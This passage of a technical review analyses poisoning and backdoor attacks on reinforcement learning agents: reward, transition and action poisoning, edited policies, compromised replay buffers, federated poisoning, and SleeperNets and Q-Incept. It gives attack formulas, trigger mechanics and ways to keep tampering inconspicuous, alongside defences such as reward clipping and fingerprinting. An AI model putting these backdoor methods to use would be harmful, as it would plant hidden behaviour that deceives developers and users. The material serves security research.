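
Vyas and colleagues' more important claim is that TrojanentRL is completely robust against defences based on retraining or further training. A developer who suspects a backdoor might discard the policy and train a new one, perhaps with a different network design, but if the new training run uses the same buffer, the new policy will have the backdoor too.

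Their argument assumes that the defender keeps using the same code, and they did not run such a defence against TrojanentRL. The argument is sound under that assumption, but it no longer applies once the developer reinstalls the buffer from a trusted source and retrains from scratch. Nothing in the old policy survives this process, so TrojanentRL persists only if the developer keeps reinfecting the policy by training with the compromised buffer. Developers may well do this, because they often treat a buffer as a finished tool and have little reason to read its code.

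Vyas and colleagues present the attack as needing much less access than earlier ones. The attacker has to get malicious code into a library the victim will install, but doesn't have to break into the training machine. Attackers have done this to other software. In the "torchtriton" case, a malicious package replaced a component of the machine-learning framework PyTorch because the installer gave priority to the public copy. Once installed, a corrupted buffer can read and change complete episodes, which is the access an outer-loop attacker wants. None of the precedents the researchers cite involved a reinforcement learning component.

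### Editing a finished policy

The same paper describes InfrectroRL, an attack on the parameters of a policy that has already finished training. The attacker either downloads the policy, edits it and uploads the altered copy under a similar name, or intercepts the policy before deployment. The attacker needs no training data, and the computation takes minutes.

The attacker chooses one neuron in the network's first layer and sets its connections to pixels outside the trigger area to zero. They calculate the pixel values that activate this neuron most strongly and use them as the trigger. They also edit the later layers so that the signal passes through one neuron in each and makes the target action score higher than all others. This path stays almost inactive on ordinary images.

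Across the six Atari games, the target action followed the trigger at least 99 per cent of the time, and the edited policies kept 85 to 100 per cent of their normal performance. Vyas and colleagues also tested two published defences, SHINE and BIRD. With SHINE in place, a policy poisoned by TrojDRL scored 20.9 in Pong, close to the maximum of 21, while a policy edited by InfrectroRL scored −20.4.

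InfrectroRL is a borderline case of a training-time attack because it changes the policy after training ends. The simulator, rewards, stored experience and training code can all be clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack. A developer who recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the policy at the end of training could detect the change by comparing it with the fingerprint of the deployed file. This check would not reveal a backdoor planted during training, because the original file would already contain it.

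## How do altered rewards or environments change what an agent learns?

An attacker who controls the training signal can change an agent's policy without editing it directly. In a policy-replacement attack, the attacker alters rewards or transitions so that a chosen target policy looks best, and the agent learns that policy through ordinary training.

### The attacker's problem

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the smallest change that makes the target policy π† better than every other policy by a margin ε:

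minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, subject to ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε for every other policy π

R is the original reward function, R̂ is the altered one, and ρ̂(π) is the average reward per step that policy π earns under R̂. The paper uses this average instead of the discounted return. The bars measure the size of the change from R to R̂, for example as the total change over all states and actions or as the largest single change. Agents learn imperfectly, so without the margin they might settle on a policy that is almost as good as the target.

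Suppose a task has one state and two actions. Action A pays 1, action B pays 0, and γ is 0.9, so an honest agent always chooses A and earns a return of 10. The attacker wants B to win by 0.1 per step, and has at least three ways to arrange it:

| Change | Reported return from always choosing B | Total change | Largest single change | Rewards stay between 0 and 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise B to 1.1 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | No |
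| Lower A to 0.45 and raise B to 0.55 | 5.5 | 1.1 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Lower A to −0.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | No |

Whichever change the attacker makes, B still gives a reward of 0 after deployment. Raising only B's reward is the easiest change to notice, because no agent could get 11 on this task with unaltered rewards. Changing both rewards keeps them within the normal range, but the reported return falls to about half of what a developer might expect.

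The changes also differ in how long the attacker must keep making them. Once the agent has learned to choose B, an attacker who raised B's reward must falsify it at every step for the rest of training. An attacker who only lowered A's reward has little left to do, because the agent rarely tries A. Rakhsha and colleagues found this difference in a simulated task with four states. The average amount of tampering per step fell towards zero when the attacker left the target policy's rewards alone, but the total kept growing in proportion to time when the attacker altered them.

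Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker only has to make the target policy outperform the policies that differ from it in a single state. In a task with 100 states and two actions, that means 100 comparisons instead of about 2¹⁰⁰. If the attacker leaves the target policy's own rewards unchanged, the best solution lowers the reward of each competing action just enough to make it worse than the target's action. A solution always exists if the size of the rewards is unlimited, and the researchers computed one for 100 states in under a second.

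### Changing what actions lead to

An attacker can also leave the rewards unchanged and alter the transitions between states. For example, someone who influences demand for a product changes how quickly a warehouse empties without altering its accounts. One method from the same paper picks the state with the lowest expected future reward under the target policy and makes other actions more likely to lead there. The agent learns to avoid those actions because they do lead to worse outcomes in the altered environment.

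Transition attacks don't always work. If every state and action gives the same reward, the attacker gains nothing by sending the agent somewhere else. In the four-state task, reward attacks succeeded at every margin up to 1, but transition attacks became impossible above 0.85. Finding the smallest effective transition attack for a 100-state task took 157 seconds, even with an approximate method. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extended the analysis to an attacker who can manipulate both rewards and transitions.

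All of these attackers fully know the original rewards and transitions, which is a strong assumption outside a simulator. They don't need to know which learning algorithm the agent uses.

### How large must each change be?

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens if the attacker can change each reward by no more than Δ. They studied Q-learning. An attacker who adds Δ at every step raises every return by Δ/(1 − γ). The agent's value estimates therefore end up within that distance of the honest values, whatever the attacker does. Two estimates can move towards each other by at most twice as much, so the agent still learns the honest policy if

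Δ < (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action) / 2

In the one-state task, always choosing A returns 10, while choosing B once and A from then on returns 9. Because the gap is 1, an attacker who can change each reward only by less than 0.05 can't make the agent learn to prefer B, provided the agent keeps exploring and reduces its learning rate suitably.

Zhang and colleagues also found a threshold above which an attack always exists. It is (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap the attacker must close, or 0.95 in this task. The two thresholds are far apart, and the true limit can lie well below the upper one. Lowering A and raising B by 0.55 each is enough here. In their experiments, attacks succeeded with changes of 0.1 on a task whose upper threshold was 0.132.

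The lower threshold suggests defending the agent by designing rewards so that the best action earns a much higher return than any other. That is easier in a toy problem than in driving, where two reasonable actions often lead to nearly the same return.

### Attacks that follow the agent's progress

A non-adaptive attacker sets the reward changes in advance, so the same action in the same state always receives the same change. An adaptive attacker also uses the agent's current value estimates to choose each change.

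Zhang and colleagues compared non-adaptive and adaptive attacks on a row of five cells with a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gave a reward of −0.1, and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the agent to walk into the wall whenever it stood in the leftmost cell. A non-adaptive attacker can teach this only when the agent happens to reach that cell, and in the worst case the wait grows exponentially with the number of states. The adaptive attacker first rewards moves towards the leftmost cell, then teaches the bad action once the agent arrives. If there are several target cells, the attacker starts with the one farthest from the agent's starting point and works back.

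The agent's policy differed from the target for an average of 30.4 steps under the adaptive attack and 9,430 under the non-adaptive one. Those figures exaggerate the benefit of adapting, because the adaptive attacker could change each reward by up to 1 and the non-adaptive attacker by only 0.2. In a fairer test, on rows of three to twelve cells, every attacker had a limit of 2. The delay still grew roughly exponentially with row length for the best non-adaptive attack and only linearly for the adaptive ones. With a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks did no better than the others.

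Adaptive attackers must be able to make large changes and read the learner's internal state. A person who submits false ratings can change rewards but can't normally read the learner's value table. An attacker who can read it has probably already compromised the training machine.

### When rewards have fixed limits

Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that restricting rewards to a fixed range can defeat an attack that uses little manipulation. Their attacker must keep rewards between 0 and 1 and may interfere only when the agent departs from the target policy, because otherwise the total manipulation would grow with every episode.

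One counterexample has two states and episodes of two steps. In state 1, the target action keeps the agent there and gives a reward of 0.25. The other action moves it to state 2, where the target action gives a reward of 0.6. An agent that starts in state 1 and follows the target policy receives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker can cut the reward for moving to state 2 to 0, but the agent then receives 0.6 by taking the target action there, so the attacker can't make moving look worse than staying.

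Swapping the agent's actions without changing its rewards also fails. When the agent tries to move, the attacker can make it stay instead, but then trying to move earns the same reward as staying, so the agent has no reason to prefer staying. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced these attacks, gives guarantees only for a restricted set of target policies.

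An attacker who can alter both actions and rewards can make the agent learn a target policy. Whenever the agent departs from that policy, the attacker executes the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the example, trying to move now leaves the agent in state 1 with a total of 0.25, so staying is better. Rangi and colleagues proved that this works for any target policy, against any learner that meets a standard efficiency condition, and without knowledge of the environment. The number of alterations grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, which is about 1,000 alterations in a million episodes, ignoring constant factors.

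The impossibility result also depends on the attacker's budget. An attacker willing to falsify the target action's reward could raise it from 0.25 to 0.5 in state 1, and staying would then earn 1.0, compared with 0.6. The attacker would have to do this in every episode, which would give a defender many more chances to notice.

### A test for tasks that resist cheap attacks

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turned these separate results into a general test for linear Markov decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. The test calculates ε*, the largest margin by which altered rewards can favour the target policy while leaving that policy's own rewards unchanged. If ε* is positive, the amount of tampering needed per episode can fall towards zero. If not, a standard learner will resist the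 attack unless the attacker keeps up the tampering. In the counterexample from Rangi and colleagues, ε* is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

The researchers tried the test on three simulated control tasks, each with a chosen target behaviour. A two-legged robot had to run backwards, a car had to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum had to stay at a right angle instead of upright. They collected 100 environments that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust, and trained for up to 20,000 episodes in each. Attacks succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of the vulnerable environments, depending on the task, and failed in 88 to 93 per cent of the robust ones.

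These tasks aren't naturally linear, so the researchers first trained a neural network to represent each one in linear form. The representation varied between runs, and the same task could come out as vulnerable in one run and robust in another, so a developer can't treat "robust" as a fixed property of a robot or a simulator. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may not carry over to the original task.

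### Attacking without knowing the task

Rangi and colleagues designed an attack that changes only the rewards, for cases where the attacker doesn't know the environment and rewards have no fixed limits. The attacker estimates the average rewards during training. Whenever the agent departs from the target, the attacker imposes a penalty large enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain later. The number of false rewards again grows with the square root of the number of episodes, but each can be very large. If average rewards lie between −1 and 1 and 100 steps remain, the penalty is about −200, which even a loose check on the reward range would catch.

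*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* studies an attacker with a more modest goal, which is to make the agent perform badly. The attacker knows neither the algorithm nor how the environment works. In the "action evasion" attack, the attacker picks an arbitrary action for each state and penalises the agent for taking it. In a maze, this will probably penalise the only correct turn at some junction, but in an open room the agent can take another route and lose little. The "action inducing" attack handles such cases by penalising every action except an arbitrary one, which leaves the agent following a more or less random policy.

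In one study, researchers tested six learning algorithms, including PPO and two variants of DQN, on eight standard control tasks, altering between 0.5 and 20 per cent of training steps. The attacks usually lowered the score of the best policy the agent found, although a DQN variant on a lunar-landing task resisted them. Altering rewards at random moments had little effect in most cases. If every action loses the same amount of reward on average and all episodes have the same length, the best policy does not change.

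*Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) applies reward poisoning to an agent that controls a wireless network. The attacker, who knows the environment and the learning algorithm, waits until the agent's recent rewards are high, then reverses the sign of the reward or multiplies it by a factor below 1. In the one-state task, reversing the sign would turn A's reward into −1 and make B look better. Halving A's reward would still leave it above B's, so shrinking rewards works only where the alternatives already have nearly equal rewards.

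### Working through another agent

An attacker who controls only a second agent, the victim's peer, can't always force the victim to adopt the policy they want. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a one-move game. The peer plays a or b, and the victim earns 1 for choosing the same action and 0 for choosing the other. The victim can also do nothing and earn a fixed reward r, between 0 and 1. The peer normally plays a, so the victim learns to play a.

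An attacker who controls the peer may want the victim to do nothing, which earns the victim r. If the peer always plays a or always plays b, the victim can match it and earn 1. If the peer instead chooses between a and b with equal probability, either action earns the victim 0.5 on average, so doing nothing is better by at least ε when r is at least 0.5 + ε. The attack therefore works when r = 0.7, but no behaviour by the peer can make it work when r = 0.4.

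The researchers proved that deciding whether an attack exists in larger problems is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The peer's behaviour affects both the victim's rewards and the states it reaches, and these two effects interact. The hardness result gives a defender little protection, because an attacker needs only one attack that works, not a method that settles every case.

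The researchers' search found such attacks in a nine-state navigation task and a warehouse simulation. In the warehouse, the attacker controlled customer demand and wanted the manager to top up the stock to exactly seven items. The search usually found attacks that departed less from the peer's normal behaviour than those found by simpler methods. The attacks had to depart further from that behaviour as the researchers demanded a larger margin or gave the attacker less influence over the peer, and eventually the search found none.

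All the rewards in such an attack are genuine, so a developer who checks them for impossible values or compares them with the environment's records will find nothing wrong.

### A dishonest participant in shared training

In federated training, several participants train one policy without pooling their data. Each trains on its own machine and sends the resulting parameters or updates to a server, which combines them. If the server simply averages the updates, one participant can outweigh the rest. Suppose nine participants send updates that would raise a parameter by 1, and the tenth, an attacker, sends one that would lower it by 100. The average is −9.1, so the parameter falls even though nine of the ten updates would have raised it.

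In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a dishonest participant poisons its own copy of the environment, trains on it and submits the resulting harmful update. The server never receives the false rewards, so it can't check them. A participant can also skip the training and submit an invented update. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists attacks of this kind, from random noise to updates calculated to pull the shared policy as far off course as possible.

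Servers can combine participants' updates using rules that limit the influence of outliers, but attackers can adapt to these rules. The FedPG-BR defence withstood two known attacks but failed against a new one introduced in a 2025 paper. Some newer rules come with proofs that hold only while the number of dishonest participants stays below a stated limit.

### What a clean test reveals

A replaced policy misbehaves without a trigger, so a test in a clean environment usually exposes it, as in the five-cell column. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks* reports such a test after every stage of training, but uses it to measure damage rather than to catch attackers.

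The developer also needs to know what a good score is. In the one-state task, if an attacker only lowers A's reward, the training log shows 0 and the learned policy earns 0. Since the two figures agree, the developer may blame a badly tuned algorithm. The developer can detect the loss only by comparing the score with the 10 that an agent trained without the attack would earn.

Small losses are easier to hide. Suppose B's true reward is 0.95, and the attacker lowers A's reward from 1 to 0.85. B now appears better by 0.1, every reward stays in range, and the return is 9.5 in both the log and the clean test. A developer could easily attribute the 5 per cent shortfall from the best possible score to chance. The attack also needs only a small change to the rewards, because the true gap between A and B is only 0.05. A recommender system that slightly favours one seller could be worth a great deal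 to that seller while doing the system's owner little measurable harm.

Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker specify actions in only a few states, and a test that seldom reaches those states will reveal little about how the agent acts in them.

The test environment must also be free of the attacker's influence. If developers reuse a corrupted reward function, the test will reward the target policy just as training did. In the game with r = 0.7, a victim that has learned to do nothing earns 0.7 when paired with a normal peer, when it could have earned 1. With the attacker's peer, doing nothing is the best choice, so a test that included that peer would show no fault.

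## How do altered rewards plant a backdoor?

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by adding the trigger to a small share of training steps and, in those steps, rewarding the agent for taking the target action. The difficulty is deciding how large the reward should be.

### Fixed payments in TrojDRL and BadRL

In TrojDRL, Kiourti and colleagues placed a patch of three by three pixels in the corner of the screen at regular intervals during training, and set the reward in those steps to +1 or −1. Later attacks used other amounts, so the general rule is:

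reward in a triggered state = +c for the target action, −c for any other action

This is called static reward poisoning because c is the same in every state. The penalty matters as well as the reward, because Kiourti and colleagues' agents used an actor-critic algorithm, which makes an action more likely if its return is better than the average for that state. If the attacker gave +1 for every action, it wouldn't raise any action's return relative to that average.

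The researchers attacked agents that played six Atari games. After they poisoned as few as 20,000 of 80 million training steps, the agents took the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the trigger was present. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the researchers kept the trigger on screen from a random moment onwards and counted the steps until the agent lost a life. A clean agent lasted 723 steps on average, while the backdoored agent lasted 24, roughly the time the ball takes to return to the paddle. With no trigger, the backdoored agent lasted about as long as a clean one.

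Some of the attacks also forced the agent to take particular actions during training, but this made little difference. Without forced actions, the backdoored agent lasted 26 steps. Another version of the attack rewarded random actions in triggered states instead of one chosen action. That agent lost a life after 20 steps, but the attack needed more poisoned steps.

Cui, Han and colleagues, in *BadRL* (2023), kept the fixed payments but were more selective about when to make them. They calculated an "attack value" for each state:

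attack value = Q∗(s, best action) − Q∗(s, target action)

BadRL poisons only states whose attack value ranks near the top of those seen so far. A state's attack value is the return the agent loses by taking the attacker's target action there once and playing perfectly afterwards. In Breakout, standing still loses almost no reward while the ball is far away, but can lose a life as the ball arrives. The attacker needs a simulator of the victim's task to estimate these values.

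Cui and colleagues also adjusted the trigger's pixels so that learning from triggered images would move the network's parameters in much the same direction as ordinary training. This was meant to stop later clean training from erasing the backdoor. They set c to the smallest positive reward in each game and poisoned only 0.002 to 0.003 per cent of training steps. In all four games, the agent took the target action every time it was shown the trigger. With TrojDRL at the same poisoning rates, the agent did so 99 per cent of the time in Pong but only 16 to 35 per cent of the time in the other three games.

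Cui and colleagues are too generous in calling their attack "black-box" because the attacker doesn't know the victim's learning algorithm. As Rathbun and colleagues point out in the SleeperNets paper, tuning the trigger requires gradients from the victim's policy network, which an outsider would not normally have.

### Why a fixed payment can fail

A small task from the 2025 paper by Rathbun and colleagues shows the problem. In the start state, the agent can continue or stop. If it continues, it moves to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, whatever the agent does there. If it stops, the episode ends and it receives no reward. The attacker wants the agent to stop when it sees the trigger in the start state.

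With a fixed payment, the two returns are:

stop: c

continue: −c + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = −c + γ/(1 − γ)

Stopping is better only if c, the reward for stopping, is greater than γ/(2(1 − γ)). That threshold is 4.5 when γ is 0.9 and 49.5 when γ is 0.99, so TrojDRL's reward of 1 is too small in both cases. Forcing the agent to stop during training doesn't help, because stopping is still worth only c.

More generally, the agent will prefer the target action if 2c is larger than the discounted future return it gives up by taking that action. This probably explains why TrojDRL did so well in Breakout, where a player can often stand still for several steps without consequence, so a small c is enough. In a driving task, by contrast, one wrong merge can cause a crash and end the episode.

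The calculation above assumes that the trigger appears only in the start state. If it also appears at random in later steps, an agent that continues can collect +c each time by taking the target action, which does no harm there. Raising c therefore makes continuing more attractive too. With γ at 0.99 and a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, the attacker needs a c of about 65 instead of 49.5. If the poisoning rate is above about 2 per cent, no value of c is large enough.

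Large payments can also spoil the agent's ordinary behaviour. In another example from the SleeperNets paper, a fast and a slow route lead to the same prize, and the slow one takes one step longer. An honest agent takes the fast route because γ makes a later prize worth less. During poisoned training, however, every extra step brings another chance of seeing the trigger and collecting c. If the prize is g, the slow route becomes better when

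β × c > (1 − γ) × g

With a prize of 1, a γ of 0.99 and a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, if c exceeds 2, the agent learns to take the slow route even without the trigger. A developer may notice the lower return.

The two examples show that a c that is too small leaves the trigger without effect, while one that is too large damages the policy the developer sees. Rathbun and colleagues proved that for any fixed c, the attack fails in some tasks, though the Atari results show that a fixed c can work in others.

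### Dynamic reward poisoning

SleeperNets replaces the fixed payment with one that depends on what happens next. In a triggered state, the attacker sets the reward to

r = 1 − γV(s′) if the agent took the target action

r = 0 − γV(s′) if it took any other action

The altered reward is 1 − γV(s′) for the target action and −γV(s′) for any other action, where V(s′) is the value of the next state and γ is the discount factor. The agent's return is this reward plus γV(s′). The γV(s′) terms cancel, so the target action is worth exactly 1 and every other action is worth 0, whatever comes later.

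In the start-state task with γ at 0.9, continuing leads to a state worth 10. The attacker sets the reward for continuing to −9, which cancels the 9 in discounted later rewards and leaves a total of 0. Stopping gives a reward of 1, with nothing subtracted because the episode is over, so the agent learns to stop. When γ is 0.99, the next state is worth 100 and the false reward is −99, but the totals are still 0 and 1, so the attacker doesn't have to guess a value of c for each task.

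This change alone would damage the agent's ordinary behaviour. An agent that has learned to stop at the trigger gets only 1 from the triggered start state, compared with 9 from the ordinary one. Suppose an earlier, unrewarded step leads to the start state. That step is normally worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, but only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if the trigger appears next, so the agent might learn to avoid the start state.

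The attacker prevents this by correcting the reward for the preceding step:

new reward = old reward + γ × (value without the trigger − value with the trigger)

In this case the correction is 0.9 × (9 − 1) = 7.2, so the earlier step is still worth 7.2 + 0.9 = 8.1. The correction changes as the agent learns. Early in training, an agent that always continues gets 0 from the triggered state, so the attacker adds 8.1 instead of 7.2.

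### What the theorems guarantee

Rathbun and colleagues proved two theorems about a task whose rewards have been altered in this way. The first, on attack success, is that a policy is optimal in triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there. The second, on stealth, is that a policy is optimal in ordinary states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

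Both follow from the cancellations above. In a triggered state, the value of any policy equals the probability that it takes the target action, so the agent can improve its return there only by taking that action more often. In an ordinary state, every policy, good or bad, has the same value as it would without the attack, so the attack never gives the agent a reason to prefer a different policy there during training.

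The theorems depend on several assumptions:

- **The trigger never occurs naturally.** If an ordinary observation could contain it, the same observation would sometimes earn the honest reward and sometimes the false one. Rathbun and colleagues say that the attack can still work in practice if such observations are rare enough.
- **Each triggered observation comes from only one ordinary observation.** An image patch can break this rule, because two frames that differ only underneath the patch look identical once it is added. The researchers found that this did not hinder the attack.
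- **The attacker knows the value of the current policy in every state.** A real attacker has to estimate it.
- **The attacker can set rewards of any size.**

The guarantee also requires the learning algorithm to find an optimal policy, which a neural network trained for a limited time may not do. The theorems hold at any poisoning rate above zero, so they don't establish how many triggered steps the agent needs to see.

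Cui and colleagues had already proved a weaker result, also for triggers that never occur naturally. They showed that if each targeted state has a single best action, some alteration of the task makes a backdoored policy optimal. But their theorem doesn't show that BadRL's fixed rewards alter the task in this way.

### How SleeperNets estimates the missing values

Because SleeperNets works in the outer loop, the attacker can estimate a state's value by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it. An estimate from one episode is noisy but correct on average. The attacker picks the steps to poison at random, up to the poisoning rate.

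The practical version adds two settings to the theoretical one. The first, c, makes the difference between actions larger by replacing the rewards of 1 and 0 with +c and −c. The second, α, controls how much of the next state's value the attacker subtracts. The attacker subtracts all of it when α is 1, as in the theory. When α is 0, the reward in triggered states is a fixed ±c with nothing subtracted, but the attacker still corrects the preceding reward.

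### The experiments

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on agents trained with PPO in six environments. They trained three times for each setting, each time with a different random seed, which determines the network's starting parameters and other chance events. The table gives the average attack success rate, followed by the relative benign return, both in per cent. The researchers capped both at 100.

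| Environment | Maximum poisoning rate | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, restricted | BadRL, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 100 / 99.0 | 57.2 / 91.4 | 0.2 / 100 |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 100 / 96.5 | 86.7 / 81.3 | 70.6 / 83.6 |
| Car Racing | 0.5% | 100 / 97.0 | 73.0 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 98.1 |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100 / 100 | 97.5 / 100 | 38.8 / 100 |
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100 / 100 | 99.8 / 97.7 | 99.3 / 84.4 |
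| Qbert | 0.03% | 100 / 100 | 98.4 / 100 | 47.2 / 100 |

SleeperNets reached 100 per cent success in every environment and kept the benign return at 96.5 per cent or more. Its advantage over TrojDRL was small in the two Atari games and in Bitcoin trading, and much larger in the driving tasks, where individual actions matter more. On Highway Merge, TrojDRL needed a poisoning rate of 2.5 per cent to exceed 90 per cent success, ten times the rate SleeperNets needed, and at that rate the agent's benign return fell by 11 per cent.

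The success rates are more convincing than the differences in benign return, because benign return varied a lot between runs. On Safety Car, for example, the standard deviation was 25 percentage points for SleeperNets and 31 for TrojDRL, so the gap between 96.5 and 81.3 could be due to chance.

### Were the rivals at a disadvantage?

The researchers compared SleeperNets with restricted versions of TrojDRL and BadRL. TrojDRL could not change the agent's actions, and BadRL used the same hand-made trigger as the other attacks instead of a tuned one. They argued that this isolates the effect of the reward rule, since any of the attacks could use a tuned trigger. This is a reasonable way to compare reward rules, but it doesn't show how SleeperNets would perform against the full BadRL.

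BadRL poisons only states where the target action would do serious damage. Highway Merge has very few of these, so BadRL poisoned almost nothing there and scored 0.2 per cent. The success measure also put it at a disadvantage. Rathbun and colleagues showed the trigger at every step, but BadRL is designed for an attacker who chooses when to show it, and Cui and colleagues had counted only the states the attacker chose. A backdoor that works only at critical moments would score badly on the SleeperNets test but could still cause a crash.

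The choice of settings favored SleeperNets in one way and its rivals in another. The researchers reported the best result for each attack, and usually tried six combinations of c and α for SleeperNets but only two values of c for each rival. However, they mostly chose the values of c to suit the rivals, keeping c low enough that TrojDRL and BadRL did not seriously reduce the agent's ordinary return.

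### Which part of the attack made the difference?

In Car Racing, SleeperNets succeeded only 22 to 23 per cent of the time with α at 0, which means no future value was subtracted, but 97 to 100 per cent with α at 1. In Breakout it succeeded every time at every value of α the researchers tried, so the subtraction was unnecessary there.

On Highway Merge, the 100 per cent in the table apparently comes from runs with α at 0 and a large c, so it is evidence for working in the outer loop and correcting the preceding reward, but not for subtracting the next state's value. The researchers also tried smaller values of c on this task. With c at 10, success rose from 83.5 per cent with no subtraction to 99.3 per cent with full subtraction. With c at 5, even full subtraction averaged only 33.5 per cent, with a spread that suggests one of the three runs succeeded and the other two failed. According to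 the theorems, any positive c should be enough eventually, but the network evidently needed a larger one in the time available.

### How the poisoning rate fell to 0.001 per cent

On Breakout, SleeperNets started with a limit of poisoning 0.03 per cent of training steps, or 300 in every million. During training, the attacker kept checking how often the trigger worked and skipped poisoning whenever the success rate was 100 per cent. If the agent began to forget the backdoor, the rate fell and the attacker resumed poisoning.

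Because the agent learned the backdoor early, the attacker rarely had to poison again. The poisoning rate fell to 0.001 per cent on Breakout, which is 10 steps in a million, and to 0.0006 per cent in Bitcoin trading. Rathbun and colleagues applied the same rule to TrojDRL and BadRL, but those attacks reached 100 per cent success less often and so stopped poisoning less often.

Such a low rate would make the altered steps hard to find by random inspection. However, the attacker needs continuing access to the training machine to test the trigger on the unfinished policy throughout training and to stop at the right moment. The rate therefore does not apply to someone who can only contribute a fixed set of poisoned records in advance.

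### Later attacks and the problem of abnormal rewards

SleeperNets was the strongest attack in a 2024 comparison by Rathbun and colleagues, who left the design of the trigger for later work. *TooBadRL* (2025), one of the attacks developed since, optimises when to insert the trigger, which parts of the observation to change and what values to give them. With PPO, it reports success rates of 97 to nearly 100 per cent on four control tasks, including a simulated two-legged walker, and performance close to that of clean agents when the trigger is absent.

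*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026), which treats TrojDRL, BadRL and SleeperNets as earlier work, studies robots that combine several kinds of input, only some of which an attacker can change. The paper reports that its attack, which uses printable triggers, consistently outperformed existing backdoor attacks in tests on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

The main weakness of SleeperNets is the size of its false rewards, which a better trigger doesn't fix. Dynamic poisoning sets the right amount for each step, but it doesn't reduce the amount needed to overcome a large future return. In the start-state task with γ at 0.99, fixed false rewards for stopping and continuing must differ by more than 99. SleeperNets gives 1 for stopping and −99 for continuing, a difference of 100. The task's unaltered rewards are all between 0 and 1.

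Setting α to 0 doesn't solve this either. The successful Highway Merge attack used false rewards as large as ±40 in a task where honest rewards are always positive, according to Rathbun and colleagues (2025). The SleeperNets paper acknowledges that its false rewards can grow without limit and that a developer who looks for outliers may find them.

A developer might also defeat the attack by accident, because training software often clips rewards to a fixed range. If the range is 0 to 1 in the start-state task with γ at 0.9, the false reward of −9 becomes 0. Continuing is then worth 9 and stopping is still worth 1, so the agent ignores the trigger.

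## Can a backdoor be planted without abnormal rewards?

Many backdoor attacks depend on false rewards outside the range the task can produce. A developer can flag these rewards, which reveals that something is wrong, or clip them to that range, which weakens the attack. Clipping alone may leave the intruder unnoticed because training continues with the clipped rewards.

In the start-state example, the agent can stop and earn nothing, or continue and collect 1 at every later step. The attacker wants it to stop at the trigger. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, stopping is worth at most 1, while continuing is worth 9 when γ is 0.9. Continuing is better whenever γ is above 0.5. Rathbun and colleagues used this example to prove that neither fixed nor dynamic false rewards can work in every task under this limit, even with forced actions.

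The older attacks can still work where the target action reduces the agent's total reward only slightly. In Breakout, SleeperNets and TrojDRL succeeded at least 99 per cent of the time with limited rewards.

### Q-Incept: changing the recorded action

Rathbun and colleagues presented Q-Incept at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. The attack keeps every reward within the natural range and falsifies the record of what the agent did.

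Suppose the agent sees the ordinary start state, continues, and goes on to earn 9. After the episode, the attacker opens the stored record, adds the trigger to the start-state observation, changes "continue" to "stop" and sets the reward for that step to 1. The later steps stay as they were. According to the record, the agent stopped at the trigger and then collected all the rewards that really came from continuing:

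stop: 1 + 9 = 10

continue: 0 + 9 = 9

During training, stopping at the trigger looks better than continuing, although no reward is above 1. After deployment nobody edits the outcome, so an agent that stops there earns nothing.

To do this, the attacker has to know which recorded actions turned out well. Q-Incept trains its own DQN on the victim's unaltered experience and uses it to estimate the value of each action. It then compares the recorded action's value with the average value of the agent's current policy. When selecting steps to poison, it prioritizes those where the difference is large in either direction.

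If the action was better than average, the attacker relabels it as the target action and gives the step the highest reward seen so far. If it was worse, the attacker leaves the action unchanged and, unless it was already the target action, gives the step the lowest reward seen so far, so the agent associates ignoring the trigger with bad results. In most of the test environments, the attacker relabelled the action in about half of the poisoned steps.

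### What the theorems leave open

Rathbun and colleagues analysed an idealised version of the attack, in which taking the target action in a triggered state always leads wherever the best ordinary action would have led. They proved that the target action is then the best choice in every triggered state. They also proved that the attack doesn't change the best behaviour in ordinary states, which is also true of SleeperNets.

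The theorems make the same assumptions about the trigger as the SleeperNets theorems, and they likewise assume that the attacker knows the true values. In practice, Q-Incept has to estimate these values, and its estimates are poor early in training, so it starts poisoning only after the victim has completed 4 to 10 per cent of its training.

The first theorem is also a little weaker than it sounds. Its proof omits the limits on rewards and shows only that the target action is at least as good as any other. With the limits in place, the target action can tie with the best ordinary action.

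A tie can happen because the idealised attack offsets each bonus or penalty by changing the preceding reward. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and both the current and the preceding reward are 0. The attacker can't give a bonus for the target action, because the preceding reward can't go lower to offset it. The attacker can't penalise other actions either, because the current reward is already at the minimum. Consecutive rewards of 0 are common in tasks that give rewards only occasionally.

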